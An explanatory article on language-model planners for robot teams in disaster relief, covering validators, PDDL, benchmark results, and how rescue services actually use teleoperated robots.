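# Why language-model planners are not yet used to direct robots in disaster relief and other dangerous fieldwork

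## How would a language model plan for a team of robots?

Field robotics deals with robots that work outside factories and laboratories, in places that nobody has prepared for them, such as collapsed buildings, flooded streets, forests and mines. A warehouse robot drives past the same shelves every day, but a field robot may find a tree across a road that its map shows as open. Most field robots have little autonomy. An operator, the person who gives the robots their mission and can stop or correct them, steers each one from a distance with a handheld controller (teleoperation), so a bigger team usually needs more operators.

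Researchers have tried to replace some of that steering with large language models (LLMs), programs that are trained on very large amounts of text and write replies to instructions. With an LLM planner, the operator states a goal in ordinary words, the model breaks it into steps, and other programs carry out the steps. Research groups have run such planners outdoors with up to four robots, but they are not yet widely used in disaster relief or other dangerous fieldwork.

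The attraction is that the operator can leave things out. Ravichandran, Cladera and colleagues (2025), in *Heterogeneous Robot Collaboration in Unstructured Environments with Grounded Generative Intelligence*, point out that an older planner built to find every vehicle in an area needs changes to its core algorithm before it can look for paths through a cave. A language model has general knowledge to draw on instead. Ravichandran, Murali and colleagues (2024), in *SPINE*, give a simplified case: the operator types "I need to cross the river", and the map shows a dock but no boat. The model proposes a search of the dock, because boats are often near docks, and the robot drives there and finds one. (The standing instructions for the group's later system, SPINE-HT, contain the hint that boats are near docks, so some of the general knowledge comes from the developers.)

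### One storm, stage by stage

SPINE-HT extends SPINE from one robot to a mixed team. Its example mission is "There was a storm. Establish communications and survey for damage." The outdoor trials used similar missions instead, such as ones involving chemical spills and a missing person. The team consists of a drone and three ground robots. Spot walks on four legs, moves fast and carries a camera. The Husky is a heavy wheeled robot, slow but able to climb kerbs and steep slopes, with a laser scanner and no camera. The Jackal is a small wheeled robot, here with a powerful radio.

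The model receives three inputs as text. The first is the mission, together with a description of the team like the one above. The second is a semantic map, which records named places and objects. Suppose the map dates from before the storm and lists five places: a depot where the robots start, a ridge, a bridge, a village and a quarry. Links on the map show that a robot can drive from the depot to the ridge, from the depot to the bridge, and from the bridge to the village. No link leads to the quarry. The map also holds one object, a radio mast, with a link showing that a robot can see it from the village. The third input is a list of behaviours, the actions the robots can already perform, and the model may use only these. SPINE-HT has seven, five for ground robots and two for the drone, among them "navigate to a place", "map a place", "inspect an object" and "explore towards a place that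 has no known path".

From ten words of mission text the model then has to work out most of the job. "Establish communications" means, for this team, driving the Jackal and its radio to a central spot and leaving it there. That is less obvious than it sounds: a rival LLM planner that the SPINE-HT group tested began such missions sensibly but did not recognise that the job was complete once the radio robot had arrived. "Damage" has to become a list of things a camera can look for, such as fallen trees, broken masts or injured people, and SPINE-HT passes words like these on to the software that labels objects in the images. The model also has to link each part of the mission to entries on the map and to behaviours, a process called grounding, and to put the steps in order. A reasonable first plan might look like this:

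| Subtask | Robot the model asks for | Must wait for |
|---|---|---|
| Map the village from the air | the drone | nothing |
| Navigate to the ridge | the Jackal, for its radio | nothing |
| Explore towards the quarry | the Husky, for rough ground | nothing |
| Map the bridge and whatever lies near it | any | nothing |
| Inspect the mast: "is it damaged?" | any with a camera | the map of the bridge |

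A subtask is one behaviour applied to one place or object. The right-hand column matters because subtasks that don't have to wait for anything can run at the same time.

Before any robot moves, a validator, which is ordinary code with no language model in it, checks every subtask against the rules and the map. The idea is much older than language models. The Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), a notation that Ghallab, Howe and colleagues (1998), in *PDDL*, published for a planning competition, describes each action by its preconditions, which must be true beforehand, and its effects, which are the changes it makes. A classical planner, a search program, can then look for a sequence of actions that leads from the present state to the goal without breaking a precondition. Inspecting the mast would look roughly like this:

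```
(:action inspect
  :parameters (?r - robot ?o - item ?p - place)
  :precondition (and (has-camera ?r) (at ?r ?p) (visible-from ?o ?p))
  :effect (inspected ?o))
```

To inspect an object in PDDL, a robot must have a camera and be at a place from which the object is visible. Afterwards the object counts as inspected, and anything the action's effect doesn't mention is assumed to stay the same. That assumption suits a storm poorly, because rivers can rise whatever the robots do. SPINE-HT writes its preconditions into its own list of behaviours instead of using PDDL, but the logic is the same. Its "inspect" behaviour includes driving to the object, so the validator also checks that the map has a path there. When a check fails, the validator sends the model a short explanation, for instance that the object is unreachable and the model may need to find a path, and the model tries again, up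 to a fixed number of attempts.

A separate optimisation program then assigns the subtasks. For each robot *r* and each subtask *t* that is ready to start, *C*(*r*,*t*) is the distance the robot would have to travel, or a prohibitively large number if the robot cannot do the job. *X*(*r*,*t*) is 1 if the robot gets the subtask and 0 otherwise, and the program chooses the assignment with the smallest total of *C* × *X*. Every robot gets one subtask or stays idle, and no subtask goes to two robots. In the storm, the program assigns the bridge to Spot because the other three robots have jobs that suit them better.

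The robots start moving only at this point. Nav2, a standard navigation package, steers each ground robot to its destination and around obstacles. The language model does not control their wheels or legs. As the robots work, the model receives their discoveries and failures as text. For example, Spot reaches the bridge and finds the deck gone, so the link from bridge to village is removed from the map and the mast is out of reach. The drone finds a person by the road. The next plan might send the drone to look for another crossing and Spot to check whether the person is hurt, which nobody had explicitly asked for.

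### Three ways for a step to be wrong

Suppose the model, having read about one mast, outputs a step to inspect a second mast that is not on the map. This is a hallucination, a confident statement that is false or has no basis in the input. The validator rejects the step because the mast is not on the map. With SPINE, Ravichandran and colleagues found that the model tended to invent both destinations and links between places, and that the validator made more difference as they deleted more of the map. But rejecting a bad step does not produce a workable plan. In one SPINE-HT mission, the validator caught an invented destination, and the mission ended when the model failed to come up with a workable replacement.

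An invented step is harder to catch when it matches a real entry. Liu, Sadikoglu and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Agentic AI*, asked a planner to have a robot carry a red cube to "the rooftop helipad", a place that was not on its list. The planner had the full list of valid places, and it silently replaced the helipad with one of them, "dropoff". A check that only confirms the destination exists would let this plan through. Their checker also compares the plan with the operator's request, and it rejected the plan.

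An infeasible step is one the robots cannot carry out. "Navigate to the quarry" is infeasible because no path on the map leads there, and the validator's objection should lead the model to propose "explore towards the quarry" instead, as in the table. Driving to the village over the fallen bridge is also infeasible, but the validator will approve it until Spot has seen the gap, because it checks the plan against an out-of-date map. A validator also cannot enforce a rule that nobody has written into it. In one simulated SPINE-HT mission, the text included the rule that the robots could only talk to each other within 30 metres, but the planner treated them as connected when they were farther apart.

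A sub-optimal step works but wastes time, distance or robots. Suppose that, later in the mission, a school and a farm remain to be mapped. Spot is 40 metres from the school and 60 from the farm; the Husky is 50 metres from the school and 200 from the farm. If Spot goes to the school because it is nearer, the Husky must go to the farm, and the two robots travel 240 metres in all. Swapping the destinations cuts the total to 110. The validator would accept either plan. SPINE-HT uses an optimiser to pick the shorter one because the language model did not account for distance when it made the choice itself. The optimiser considers only distance, however, and does not account for Spot being faster.

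Liu and colleagues tested in simulation whether a planner that already has the rules also needs code to check its output. A drone had to find a victim and a rover had to drive to the spot. They ran 20 scenarios, eight of them with deliberate faults such as an unavailable robot or a corrupted position. When the planner had every rule in its instructions but nothing enforced them, 23 per cent of steps were wrongly sent to the robots. With the same instructions and a checker that had to approve each step at the moment of execution, none were. Liu and colleagues had written checks that covered the faults they planted, so the result supports keeping final approval outside the model but is much weaker evidence about faults nobody has thought of.

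### The Army laboratory's objection

Bonial, Lukin and colleagues (2024), from the US Army Research Laboratory and its partners, acknowledged rapid growth in research on LLMs in robotics in *Human-Robot Dialogue Annotation for Multi-Modal Common Ground*, but had "not seen broad adoption of LLMs in field robotics". By field robotics they meant several robots working with people on complex, changing and possibly dangerous tasks. They based this observation on the research literature and did not survey rescue services.

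Researchers have given three reasons for not yet using language-model planners in dangerous fieldwork. The first is that the models make false statements and add irrelevant information. The second is that their plans are often infeasible or sub-optimal. In one test, the best model of 2023 wrote executable plans only 12 per cent of the time, though asking the model to correct its plans had shown more promise. The third is that the proposed fixes depend on knowing the environment in advance. KnowNo, a method that lets a robot ask for help when the model is uncertain, assumed that the robot knew every object and place and that the plans were feasible. SayPlan, which adds a conventional planning step, needed a finished three-dimensional map of the building. The premise that everything relevant is on the map before planning starts is called the known-world assumption, and it fails when a storm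 has put a bridge out of use and the map doesn't show it. All of this evidence dates from 2024 or earlier, so each reason can be checked again against newer models and trials.

They also argued that in high-stakes work, people must be able to see why a system does what it does. Developers of LLM robots see this as a strength of the technology. Han-Pang Chiu, a technical director at the research institute SRI, argues in SRI's *Robot teams that talk to humans* that language models let robots describe what they see, what they are doing and why. But a language model's explanation is also generated text, and nothing guarantees that the reasons in it are the ones that produced the plan.

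Bonial and colleagues wanted people to be able to inspect what the robot understood. They extended Abstract Meaning Representation, which turns a sentence into a graph of who does what to whom, for talking to robots. Their version maps "turn", "pivot" and "rotate" to the same robot behaviour, and records whether the speaker is ordering, asking or promising and whether the robot can complete the action. The approach also relies on two-way conversation. In one recorded exchange, a commander tells the robot to continue down a hallway under an overhead light. The robot replies that it sees no such light from its position and offers to send a photo, and the commander gives a better instruction.

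To learn how people talk to robots, researchers collected 278 conversations in which volunteers directed a robot through a search while experimenters secretly played the robot. They then trained dialogue systems on these conversations. ScoutBot drove a simulated robot on orders like "drive forward 10 feet". MultiBot passed orders such as "scout Route Bravo ahead" to a mixed team of aerial and ground robots, and JUDI added speech recognition that works without an internet connection. These systems chose the stored instruction closest to what the operator had said, and they could confuse "go to the barrel then take a picture" with the same steps in reverse. None of the three could yet connect words to the objects around the robot, though work on this was under way.

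The critics had a rival method, which had its own gaps, but they saw a future use for language models in supplying background knowledge about objects and translating free speech into robot behaviours. The model does both jobs in SPINE-HT. Their laboratory helped to fund SPINE and SPINE-HT, and one of its researchers co-authored the latter. It also paid for work at Johns Hopkins APL (2024) on generative AI for robot teammates in disasters and on the battlefield. The practical difference is that an operator using MultiBot in the storm would still have had to turn "survey for damage" into orders like "scout Route Bravo".

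## Which robots work at disasters today, and who plans for them?

The Army researchers' remark about field robotics needs checking against what rescue services do. Their one figure from real disasters is in a footnote, where Bonial and colleagues wrote that only two of 40 documented disaster responses with robots involved any autonomous navigation, both times by marine robots. They took the figure from Drew (2021), *Multi-Agent Systems for Search and Rescue Applications*, a review of how close teams of robots are to being useful in rescue work, but Drew counted something else.

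### Two out of four

Drew found at least 40 documented responses with robots between 2001 and early 2021. Responders used three or more robots at once in only four of them. The robots had some autonomy in two of those four, both of which used marine robots. The other 36 or more responses involved one or two robots each, and Drew doesn't say how many of those robots had any autonomy.

Some robots used at disasters have probably had partial autonomy. *The Current State and Future Outlook of Rescue Robotics* (Delmerico, Mintchev and colleagues, 2019) mentions many deployments in which people steered the robots or the robots had partial autonomy, such as the collaborative 3D mapping of damaged buildings after the 2011 Tohoku earthquake in Japan. This mapping seems to conflict with another of Drew's statements, that robots never explicitly cooperated, although "collaborative" may only mean that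 researchers combined the maps afterwards.

Drew's tally also comes from only six publications: a handbook chapter and reports on five disasters, including the mudslide near Oso in Washington State and the 2017 Mexico City earthquake, where a team searched with a snake-shaped robot. Researchers write most reports of this kind, so the tally misses a fire department that flies a drone every week but publishes nothing. The tally ends in 2021, before researchers began using language models to plan for robots, so it cannot show whether anyone has adopted such planners since.

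The finding about teams still holds. An LLM planner is most useful when there are several different robots to coordinate, and by Drew's count rescuers had put three or more to work at once only four times in twenty years. This is partly because of the operator's workload, as Drew notes that it is hard for one person to steer even two robots at a rescue. Missions are also short, with remotely piloted search-and-rescue drones flying for about ten minutes on average, which leaves a planner little to do.

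Another reason, unrelated to planning, is that academics get credit for novelty while rescue services need equipment that works every time, according to Drew. Research robots are much less reliable than commercial ones. Proving reliability means running robots until they fail, which takes time and money and earns a researcher little credit.

### People at the controls

Five years later, the robots are much more common, and people still direct them.

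Rescuers in Kyiv may use ground robots more regularly than rescuers anywhere else. The city's State Emergency Service sends them out after Russian missile and drone strikes, when fires are burning, walls are unstable and explosives may lie in the rubble. One of the robots, the LUF-CRV, lifts wrecked cars, which often block the way to a collapsed building. Inna Kovtun, who leads the service's robot and drone team, calls the machines "an excellent tool in skilled hands" in UNITED24 Media's *5 Robots Helping Ukrainian Rescuers Save Lives After Russian Attacks* (November 2026). She says she learned to operate them at the manufacturer's site in Austria and then in Germany.

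American fire departments use their robots in a similar way. Firehouse's *Firefighting Robots* (2026) reports the Los Angeles department's view that its remotely operated machines are most valuable for keeping crews out of places they might not survive. Baker (2026) lists the robots' work as putting water on a fire, clearing debris and entering hazardous areas. A robot can be worth buying for any of these jobs without being able to plan a mission, because a person controls it.

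Drones and robotic boats are used in floods. After a typhoon hit the Guangxi region of southern China in July 2026, the Ministry of Emergency Management sent two large, long-endurance Wing Loong drones at the request of local authorities. They circled above villages that had lost mobile service and reconnected more than 180 people, according to China Daily's *Unmanned emergency solutions save lives* (2026). Volunteers brought dozens of smaller drones to carry food and medicine, and robotic boats went into dangerous water in place of rescuers. Most modern drones can hold a position or follow a set route by themselves, so some of the flying was probably automatic. But officials decided where the large drones should go, and the volunteers organised themselves.

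A month later, Nepal was short of aircraft after a flood, so a better planner would not have helped it much that week. DroneXL's *Nepal Asks Abroad For Cargo Drones As China Flies 47 Next Door* (2026) reported that the country first tested a drone able to lift 220 pounds (100 kilograms) four days after the flood, and asked other governments for more. China already had 47 drones in the air on its side of the border.

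Government agencies are also testing more capable robots. In October 2026, before any purchase, the US Department of Homeland Security brought emergency crews to El Paso, Texas, for a field assessment of Cerberus, a Spot robot fitted with cameras, an arm and radio equipment. Responders move the robot remotely and look through its cameras from a safe distance (Newsroom America, *DHS Tests Robot Dog and Wireless Networks to Extend First Responders' Reach*, 2026). The department also tested portable radio networks at the event, because tactical teams often lose their signal deep inside buildings.

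Teleoperation has lasted partly because many responders want it. The Center for Robot-Assisted Search and Rescue (CRASAR), an American group that has taken robots to disasters since the attacks of 11 September 2001, counts this among the main lessons of that first deployment. CRASAR's *The Legacy of 9/11 for Disaster Robotics* explains that responders are short of time and every disaster surprises them, so they want to see what the robot sees as it happens. After an apartment block collapsed in Florida in 2021, Robin Murphy, who long directed the centre, said in Robotics 24/7's *Champlain Towers Collapse Demonstrates Need for Disaster-Response Robots, Says Expert* that in the first phase of a response people don't want full autonomy, "if ever", but do want robots that are easier to use. The two accounts are not independent, since Murphy led the group, but Murphy started from the opposite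 view. Uncrewed Systems Technology's *Professor Robin Murphy* records that the group first assumed all its robots would be autonomous and changed its mind in the field.

Rescue services have not handed their robots over to classical planners either, even though those planners do not hallucinate. So the three objections to language models can explain only part of why LLM planners are missing from disaster work. An LLM planner has to replace a human operator who can already see the scene. It might do so by making robots easier to use, which Murphy says responders ask for.

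Emergency agencies are open to some AI tools. Texas A&M University's CLARKE grades the damage to each building in a disaster area and colours the buildings on a map by severity. According to Texas A&M Stories' *Texas A&M disaster-response AI gains national recognition, expanded use among emergency responders* (2026), people from 63 agencies in 14 US states and Puerto Rico have trained to use it. Training is not daily use, but no LLM planner has been taken up as widely. CLARKE also carries less risk than a planner that directs robots, because its output doesn't set a robot moving. If it marks a ruined house as sound, a person can look at the picture and correct it.

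In the deployments that officials and journalists have described, people choose the robots' tasks and, at least with ground robots, usually steer them too. Small pilots often go unreported, so a fire department somewhere may be testing an LLM planner.

### What robots did on their own underground

Robots can do a lot without a language model. The best evidence comes from two contests run by DARPA, the US military's research agency.

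In the Subterranean Challenge, which ended in 2021, teams sent robots underground without a map to find objects such as backpacks, mobile phones and mannequins that stood in for survivors. A team earned a point for each object it correctly identified and located to within five metres. Only one person per team, the human supervisor, could see the robots' data and send them commands during a run. Rock and concrete block radio, including an operator's video link, so the robots spent long stretches out of contact, choosing their own routes and avoiding obstacles. When they were in contact, the supervisor redirected them towards unexplored branches. The supervisor also checked what they had found before reporting it, because each team had a limited number of reports.

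The first scored round of the DARPA Subterranean Challenge took place in mines in 2019. Each team sent in several robots on four occasions over eight days, and Team Explorer, from Carnegie Mellon and Oregon State universities, beat ten others (Spice, 2019, *CMU, OSU team wins first event in DARPA Subterranean Challenge*). The next round used an unfinished nuclear power station in Washington State, where Team CoSTAR scored 16 points and beat nine rivals (The Robot Report, 2020, *Team CoSTAR wins Urban Circuit of DARPA Subterranean Challenge*). The final, in a huge cavern in Louisville, Kentucky, combined tunnels, urban spaces and caves. Team CERBERUS won the $2 million first prize, according to Robotics 24/7's *Team CERBERUS and Team Dynamo Win DARPA Subterranean Challenge Final Event*. It scored 23 of a possible 40 points and beat an Australian team on a tie-break.

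By 2021, one person could oversee several robots exploring an unknown place, which is much of what people now hope to get from an LLM planner. The software used ordinary algorithms to build a map and choose which unexplored area to visit next.

The robots could only do the mission they were built for. DARPA published the kinds of object to be found in advance, and the teams spent three years building robots to look for them. A supervisor could send a robot down the left-hand tunnel but couldn't have it carry out a typed request such as "check which of these doors still open", because nobody had written that task into the software. Language models are meant to fill this gap. They probably don't need to handle mapping, route-finding or obstacle avoidance, which already worked underground in the contest without them.

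### Finding the injured in Texas

DARPA's Triage Challenge is closer to disaster relief. Robots are meant to do a first round of triage, sorting casualties by how urgently they need help, in the opening minutes, when there are more casualties than medics can reach. According to DARPA's *Systems Competition Rules* (2026), actors and mannequins play the injured, and teams learn only the general setting beforehand, such as a building collapse after an earthquake.

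Scores in 2025 varied widely between teams and between runs. Teams gained points for identifying injuries correctly and lost points for wrong answers. According to DARPA, DART came first with 728 points, scoring 536 in one run and 192 in the other. RoboScout, from the University of Maryland, was second with 630, and the last team scored zero. UAS-DTU improved from 109 to 278 while DART's score fell, so the teams did not all find the same run difficult.

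The final ran from 5 to 13 November 2026 at Disaster City, a training site in College Station, Texas. Teams first faced four tests, which DARPA calls gates. In the first, robots had 15 minutes to find as many casualties as possible, and earlier finds were worth more. In the second, they were given the casualties' positions and had five minutes for a quick assessment. The third covered the type and location of injuries, alertness and priority for evacuation. The fourth covered heart and breathing rates. Only teams that passed at full autonomy went on to the last stage, in which robots worked alongside medics.

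Half of the score in that last stage depended on how quickly and accurately the machines found and classified casualties. Another 20 per cent depended on how many of the severely injured the medics treated in time, and the remaining 30 per cent on evacuation decisions. A team also got 15 bonus points if its machines ran autonomously for at least 60 per cent of the scenario, so a person could steer for up to 40 per cent of it without losing the bonus.

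RoboScout won the DARPA Triage Challenge and $1.5 million using three Spot robots and drones it had built itself (Violante, 2026, *DARPA Triage Challenge, vince RoboScout con droni e robot Spot*). In the scenario Violante describes, a tornado has just hit an open-air market, leaving 54 casualties. Some are in collapsed buildings and cellars, some are slumped in cars, and some are walking around asking for help.

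This is the strongest recent result for autonomous robots in anything like a disaster, but it provides little evidence about planners. DARPA states that it prioritises recognising injuries from a distance over new robots or sensors. Teams may well have used language models somewhere in their software, but DARPA wrote one mission for every team, and the scoring did not reward a robot for working out what an open-ended order meant.

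China's national rescue-robot contest, held in Guangzhou in October 2026, was closer to present practice. Its 29 teams competed in high-rise fire and natural disaster scenarios, and one test put a robot dog in a container heated to about 140°C. According to People's Daily Online's *Robotics competition drives emergency response innovation in S China's Guangzhou* (2026), the robots went in first while people directed them from a safe distance.

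### Where language models do direct robots

Language models have directed robots outside disaster work, mostly in demonstrations. In 2023 Boston Dynamics connected one of its Spot robots to ChatGPT and had it act as a tour guide in the company's building. The model had a map with short descriptions of the rooms, and chose whether the robot should go somewhere, speak or ask a question. This was a small LLM planner working in a building the company knew thoroughly, where a wrong turn would delay a visitor by a few seconds.

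Military research is harder to interpret, because announcements often use "AI" and "autonomous" without specifying the software. Vance (2026), in *Army Research Lab Demos AI & Soldier-Autonomous Teaming*, described a demonstration of soldier-robot teamwork by the laboratory where Bonial works. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon tests pack hunting with autonomous war robots* covered a DARPA experiment in which four ground vehicles detected, tracked and engaged simulated threats. Neither shows that a language model chooses the steps for robots in service, and an autonomous vehicle can operate without one, as the underground robots did.

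Factories are further along. In November 2026, Google DeepMind announced its Gemini Robotics 2.5 model and reported a proof of concept in which a humanoid robot running its models picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96 per cent success. Such work usually needs little planning, since a factory can decide in advance which parts go where, and people are nearby to pick up whatever a robot drops.

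A rescue mission has more steps, and nobody is standing by. If a mission took ten steps, each succeeded 96 per cent of the time, and any failure ruined the mission, about two missions in three would succeed (0.96 to the tenth power is 0.66). A planner that notices a failed step and finds another way can do much better, provided its new plan works.

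## Can language models now produce plans that work?

The Army researchers' figure of 12 per cent working plans comes from *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* by Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023), which tested GPT-4. Newer models have since done better.

The test used puzzles like those in the International Planning Competition, a contest for classical planners. In Blocksworld, a robot hand restacks three to five coloured blocks, moving one at a time. In Logistics, trucks carry packages within cities and aeroplanes carry them between cities. The model received a description of what each action required and changed, usually with one worked example, and wrote a plan. VAL, a program that steps through a plan and checks every precondition, determined whether the plan worked.

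GPT-4 solved 206 of 600 Blocksworld problems (34 per cent) and 28 of 200 Logistics problems (14 per cent). Of 50 people who each tried one Blocksworld problem, 39 found a working plan. The researchers then changed the names in Blocksworld without changing the rules, so that "pickup" became "attack" and "unstack" became "feast". This makes no difference to a classical planner, but GPT-4 solved only 26 of 600 renamed problems. The researchers concluded that it was matching patterns from its training text rather than reasoning from the rules. The 12 per cent figure appears to include these renamed problems, so the scores of 34 and 14 per cent are a fairer guide to how a robot planner would perform, since it would work with ordinary names.

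GPT-4 repaired many of its failed plans when the researchers sent back VAL's error messages, much as SPINE-HT's validator does, for up to 15 rounds. It fixed 41 of 50 plans in Blocksworld and 35 of 50 in Logistics, but only five of 50 when the names were scrambled. People were a less dependable check than VAL. Of 48 volunteers who saw GPT-4's suggestions, three accepted a wrong one.

### Level with the best classical planners

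Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, set a much harder test, which they have since extended to models from 2026. They took eight domains from the 2023 competition and generated 45 new tasks in each, to reduce the risk that a model had seen the tasks in training. Their largest Blocksworld task has 477 blocks, and some plans need more than 1,000 steps. For each task, the models received a formal description in PDDL, two worked examples from other domains and a list of common mistakes, and they could not use tools. VAL checked every plan, and invalid plans counted as failures. Three classical planners had 30 minutes and 8 gigabytes of memory for each task.

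Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of the 360 tasks. The best classical planner, Scorpion Maidu, solved 234, and LAMA, the usual baseline in such studies, solved 204. Among OpenAI's models, GPT-3.5 solved none, GPT-4.1 solved 20 and GPT-5 solved 205. The table shows the number solved out of 45 in each domain.

| Domain | What the plan must do | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini, scrambled names | Scorpion Maidu | LAMA |
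|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | restack blocks | 34 | 31 | 29 | 28 |
| Childsnack | make and serve sandwiches, some gluten-free | 44 | 40 | 23 | 18 |
| Floortile | have robots paint a pattern on floor tiles | 25 | 18 | 21 | 10 |
| Miconic | take lift passengers to their floors | 36 | 35 | 45 | 45 |
| Rovers | send vehicles to gather samples and images | 16 | 15 | 31 | 34 |
| Sokoban | push boxes around a grid | 15 | 14 | 22 | 21 |
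| Spanner | collect spanners and tighten nuts | 45 | 44 | 30 | 15 |
| Transport | deliver packages by truck | 30 | 34 | 33 | 33 |

Gemini's overall lead comes from two domains, Childsnack and Spanner, where a plan repeats the same short routine many times. It solved 89 tasks in those domains, while the classical planner Scorpion Maidu solved 53. Scorpion Maidu led in the other six domains, with 181 tasks solved to Gemini's 156.

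Rovers is the closest of the eight domains to robot fieldwork. Vehicles with different instruments drive between waypoints, collect samples and images, and send the data to a lander. Gemini solved 16 of the 45 tasks and LAMA solved 34. Routes, instruments and radio positions affect one another, so repeating one routine probably doesn't solve many tasks. Some of the tasks are probably much bigger than any that a team of four robots would face, so Gemini's score doesn't mean it would fail on two-thirds of storm missions.

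Corrêa and colleagues also replaced every name in the tasks with a random string. Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved 231 tasks, three fewer than Scorpion Maidu, while GPT-5's total fell from 205 to 152. In its written reasoning, Gemini often recognised four of the domains, including Sokoban, from their structure alone, so it may have drawn on similar puzzles in its training text. It never recognised Rovers, yet it solved only one fewer task there than it had with the original names. The 2023 explanation that models depend on familiar words therefore no longer fits the best models.

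Language models of similar age still differ widely in how well they plan. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested two newer models on PlanBench, a set of puzzles from Valmeekam's group. Gemini 3 Flash solved about 97 per cent without help, while GPT-5.4 solved between 7 and 49 per cent, depending on the kind of puzzle. These scores are rough, because another language model, GPT-5-mini, graded the plans, and regrading the same answers moved a score by as much as 12 percentage points. But Gemini 3 Flash led by more than 45 points on every kind of puzzle, a gap that grading errors are unlikely to explain. Stronger models have come out since, so a current test would probably show higher scores.

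### Plans that work but waste time

Corrêa and colleagues accepted any valid plan, however long, so a wasteful plan could still count. In its Blocksworld reasoning, Gemini often moved every block to the table and then built the required towers from scratch, even if part of a tower was already in place. A rescue planner that did the same would recall all the robots to the depot before giving each one its next job.

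*Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) measures this waste as an "optimality gap", which is the number of extra steps in a plan divided by the fewest steps possible. The same formula works for distance. In the earlier example with the school and the farm, the robots drove 240 metres when 110 would have been enough, a gap of 118 per cent.

Some classical planners can guarantee the shortest plan if they have enough time to finish. Corrêa and colleagues know of no method relying on a language model alone that can do this, and they judge that classical planners still have a decisive advantage here. The classical planners LAMA and Scorpion Maidu do not guarantee the shortest plan because they favor speed over plan quality.

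Language models can help classical planners find shorter plans. A classical planner guides its search with a heuristic, an estimate of how far each situation is from the goal, and two studies had language models write the heuristics. *LeanPlan* (2026) combines them with proofs that the estimate is never too high, which guarantees that a standard search method returns the shortest plan. *Hierarchical Task Network Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics* (2026) compared planners that break large tasks into smaller ones. On the 143 problems solved both with the model-written heuristics and by an established planner, the heuristics gave a shorter plan on 43, an equally long one on 97 and a longer one on three. In the Rover domain, they gave shorter plans on 22 of 26 problems. The comparison somewhat favours the language models, because it uses the best result from five models and three search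 methods.

Corrêa and colleagues also left out time and quantities, and they describe adding these to their test as an open challenge. In basic PDDL, an action takes no time and a robot has no battery level. A later version, PDDL 2.1, adds both. A boat crossing could then last 20 minutes, use a tenth of the battery and require the river to stay below a certain height throughout. *A Temporal Planning Approach for Intelligent Flood Response* (2026) uses PDDL 2.1 and a similar language, ANML, with planners built for such problems. Because Corrêa and colleagues' test covered neither time nor quantities, Gemini's 245 tasks give little indication of how well it would schedule a boat crossing before the water rises.

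### The model describes, the planner plans

Every model and planner in the test by Corrêa and colleagues started from a correct formal description. An operator in a flood has no such description, only a spoken request and an old map. One remedy is to have the language model write the description as two PDDL files, one listing the actions with their preconditions and effects, the other giving the objects, the starting situation and the goal. A classical planner then searches for a plan, and any plan it finds will work if the files describe the world correctly.

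It makes sense to leave searching to a classical planner rather than a language model, at least a small one. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested small open models on 1,040 planning questions. Some concerned a single step, such as whether an action is possible now or what it would change. Others concerned what the robot could ever reach from its present situation, which a classical planner works out by searching systematically. Larger models and longer reasoning improved the answers about single steps but hardly improved those about reachability. Having the models keep written notes on which situations they had explored did not raise overall accuracy above that of ordinary step-by-step reasoning in seven of the eight models that could use the notes. These findings may not extend to models as large as Gemini 3.1 Pro.

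How much PDDL helps depends on the language model and the puzzle. La Malfa and colleagues found that, with PDDL and a planner, GPT-5.4's scores on the four kinds of PlanBench puzzle rose from between 7 and 49 per cent to between 90 and 100 per cent. Gemini 3 Flash stayed at about 97 per cent, since it had little left to gain. In Sokoban, PDDL lowered Gemini 3 Flash's score from 76 to 68 per cent and the older Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 78 to 20 per cent.

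*PDDLCoder* (Laule, Hauswirth and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter check, running each finished plan in a simulator that the language model could not consult while it was working. The 106 problems needed plans of 2 to 557 steps. DeepSeek v4 Flash wrote PDDL, read the error messages and revised its files, up to a set limit, and solved 95 of the problems (89.6 per cent). When asked for plans directly, the same model solved 79. Two older systems that write PDDL in a fixed series of stages solved only 48 and 37. Most of their failures were files that the planner could not read, so the ability to go back and repair files probably explains much of the difference. Results also depended on the model. With the same software, gpt-oss-120b solved 56 problems and Llama 4 Scout solved none. The researchers ran each combination only once, so small differences mean little.

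### When the description is wrong

PDDLCoder failed on 11 problems. In two, the planner found no plan, which is fairly safe because no robot would move. In the other nine, it returned a plan that was valid according to the model's description but failed in the simulator.

In one test domain, for example, a robot arm sorts coloured rings onto pegs, and the rings can be stacked. The text never states that the arm cannot take a ring from underneath another, because any person would know it, and models often leave this rule out of the PDDL. The planner then finds a plan that pulls out the bottom ring. PDDLCoder has a second language model compare the finished plan with the original text, which often catches the problem. Without this check, success on the ring problems fell from 93 to 40 per cent, and 28 of the 106 problems ended in a plan that did not work. In the storm, the equivalent mistake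 would be a "drive" action without the condition that the road is above water. The classical planner would send the Husky into the flood, and a validator using the same description would accept the plan.

Mistakes in the other direction are easier to notice. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models*, describe a delivery task in which the model lists the package, the truck and both places but forgets the road between them. The planner reports failure because the truck cannot move, and the model then adds the road. This kind of repair is risky in a disaster. Every task in their benchmark had a solution, so a report that no plan existed always pointed to a mistake in the description. After a storm, the same report may mean that a bridge is down, and software that edits the description until a plan appears could wrongly add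 the bridge back to it.

In a complicated domain, a few small errors can stop a planner from finding a plan. In *Automating Domain Model Generation and Refinements for LLM-Symbolic Planning*, Liu, Kong and colleagues (2026) had models write the action rules for ten domains, then checked and revised the rules. A typical error is inventing two names for the same fact, such as "tile-clear" and "tile-free". If one action makes a tile "free" and the next requires it to be "clear", the first doesn't enable the second. On average, the planner found plans for 95 per cent of problems with rules by DeepSeek v4 Flash and 93 per cent with rules by GPT-5-mini. In Barman, a cocktail-making domain with 109 preconditions and effects, the figures were 47 and 33 per cent, and every rival method scored zero. GPT-5-mini got more than nine-tenths of the Barman rules right, but about eight were missing or wrong.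 The averages may be too high, because they count a problem as solved if the planner finds a plan under the model's own rules, and the ring puzzle shows that such a plan can still fail.

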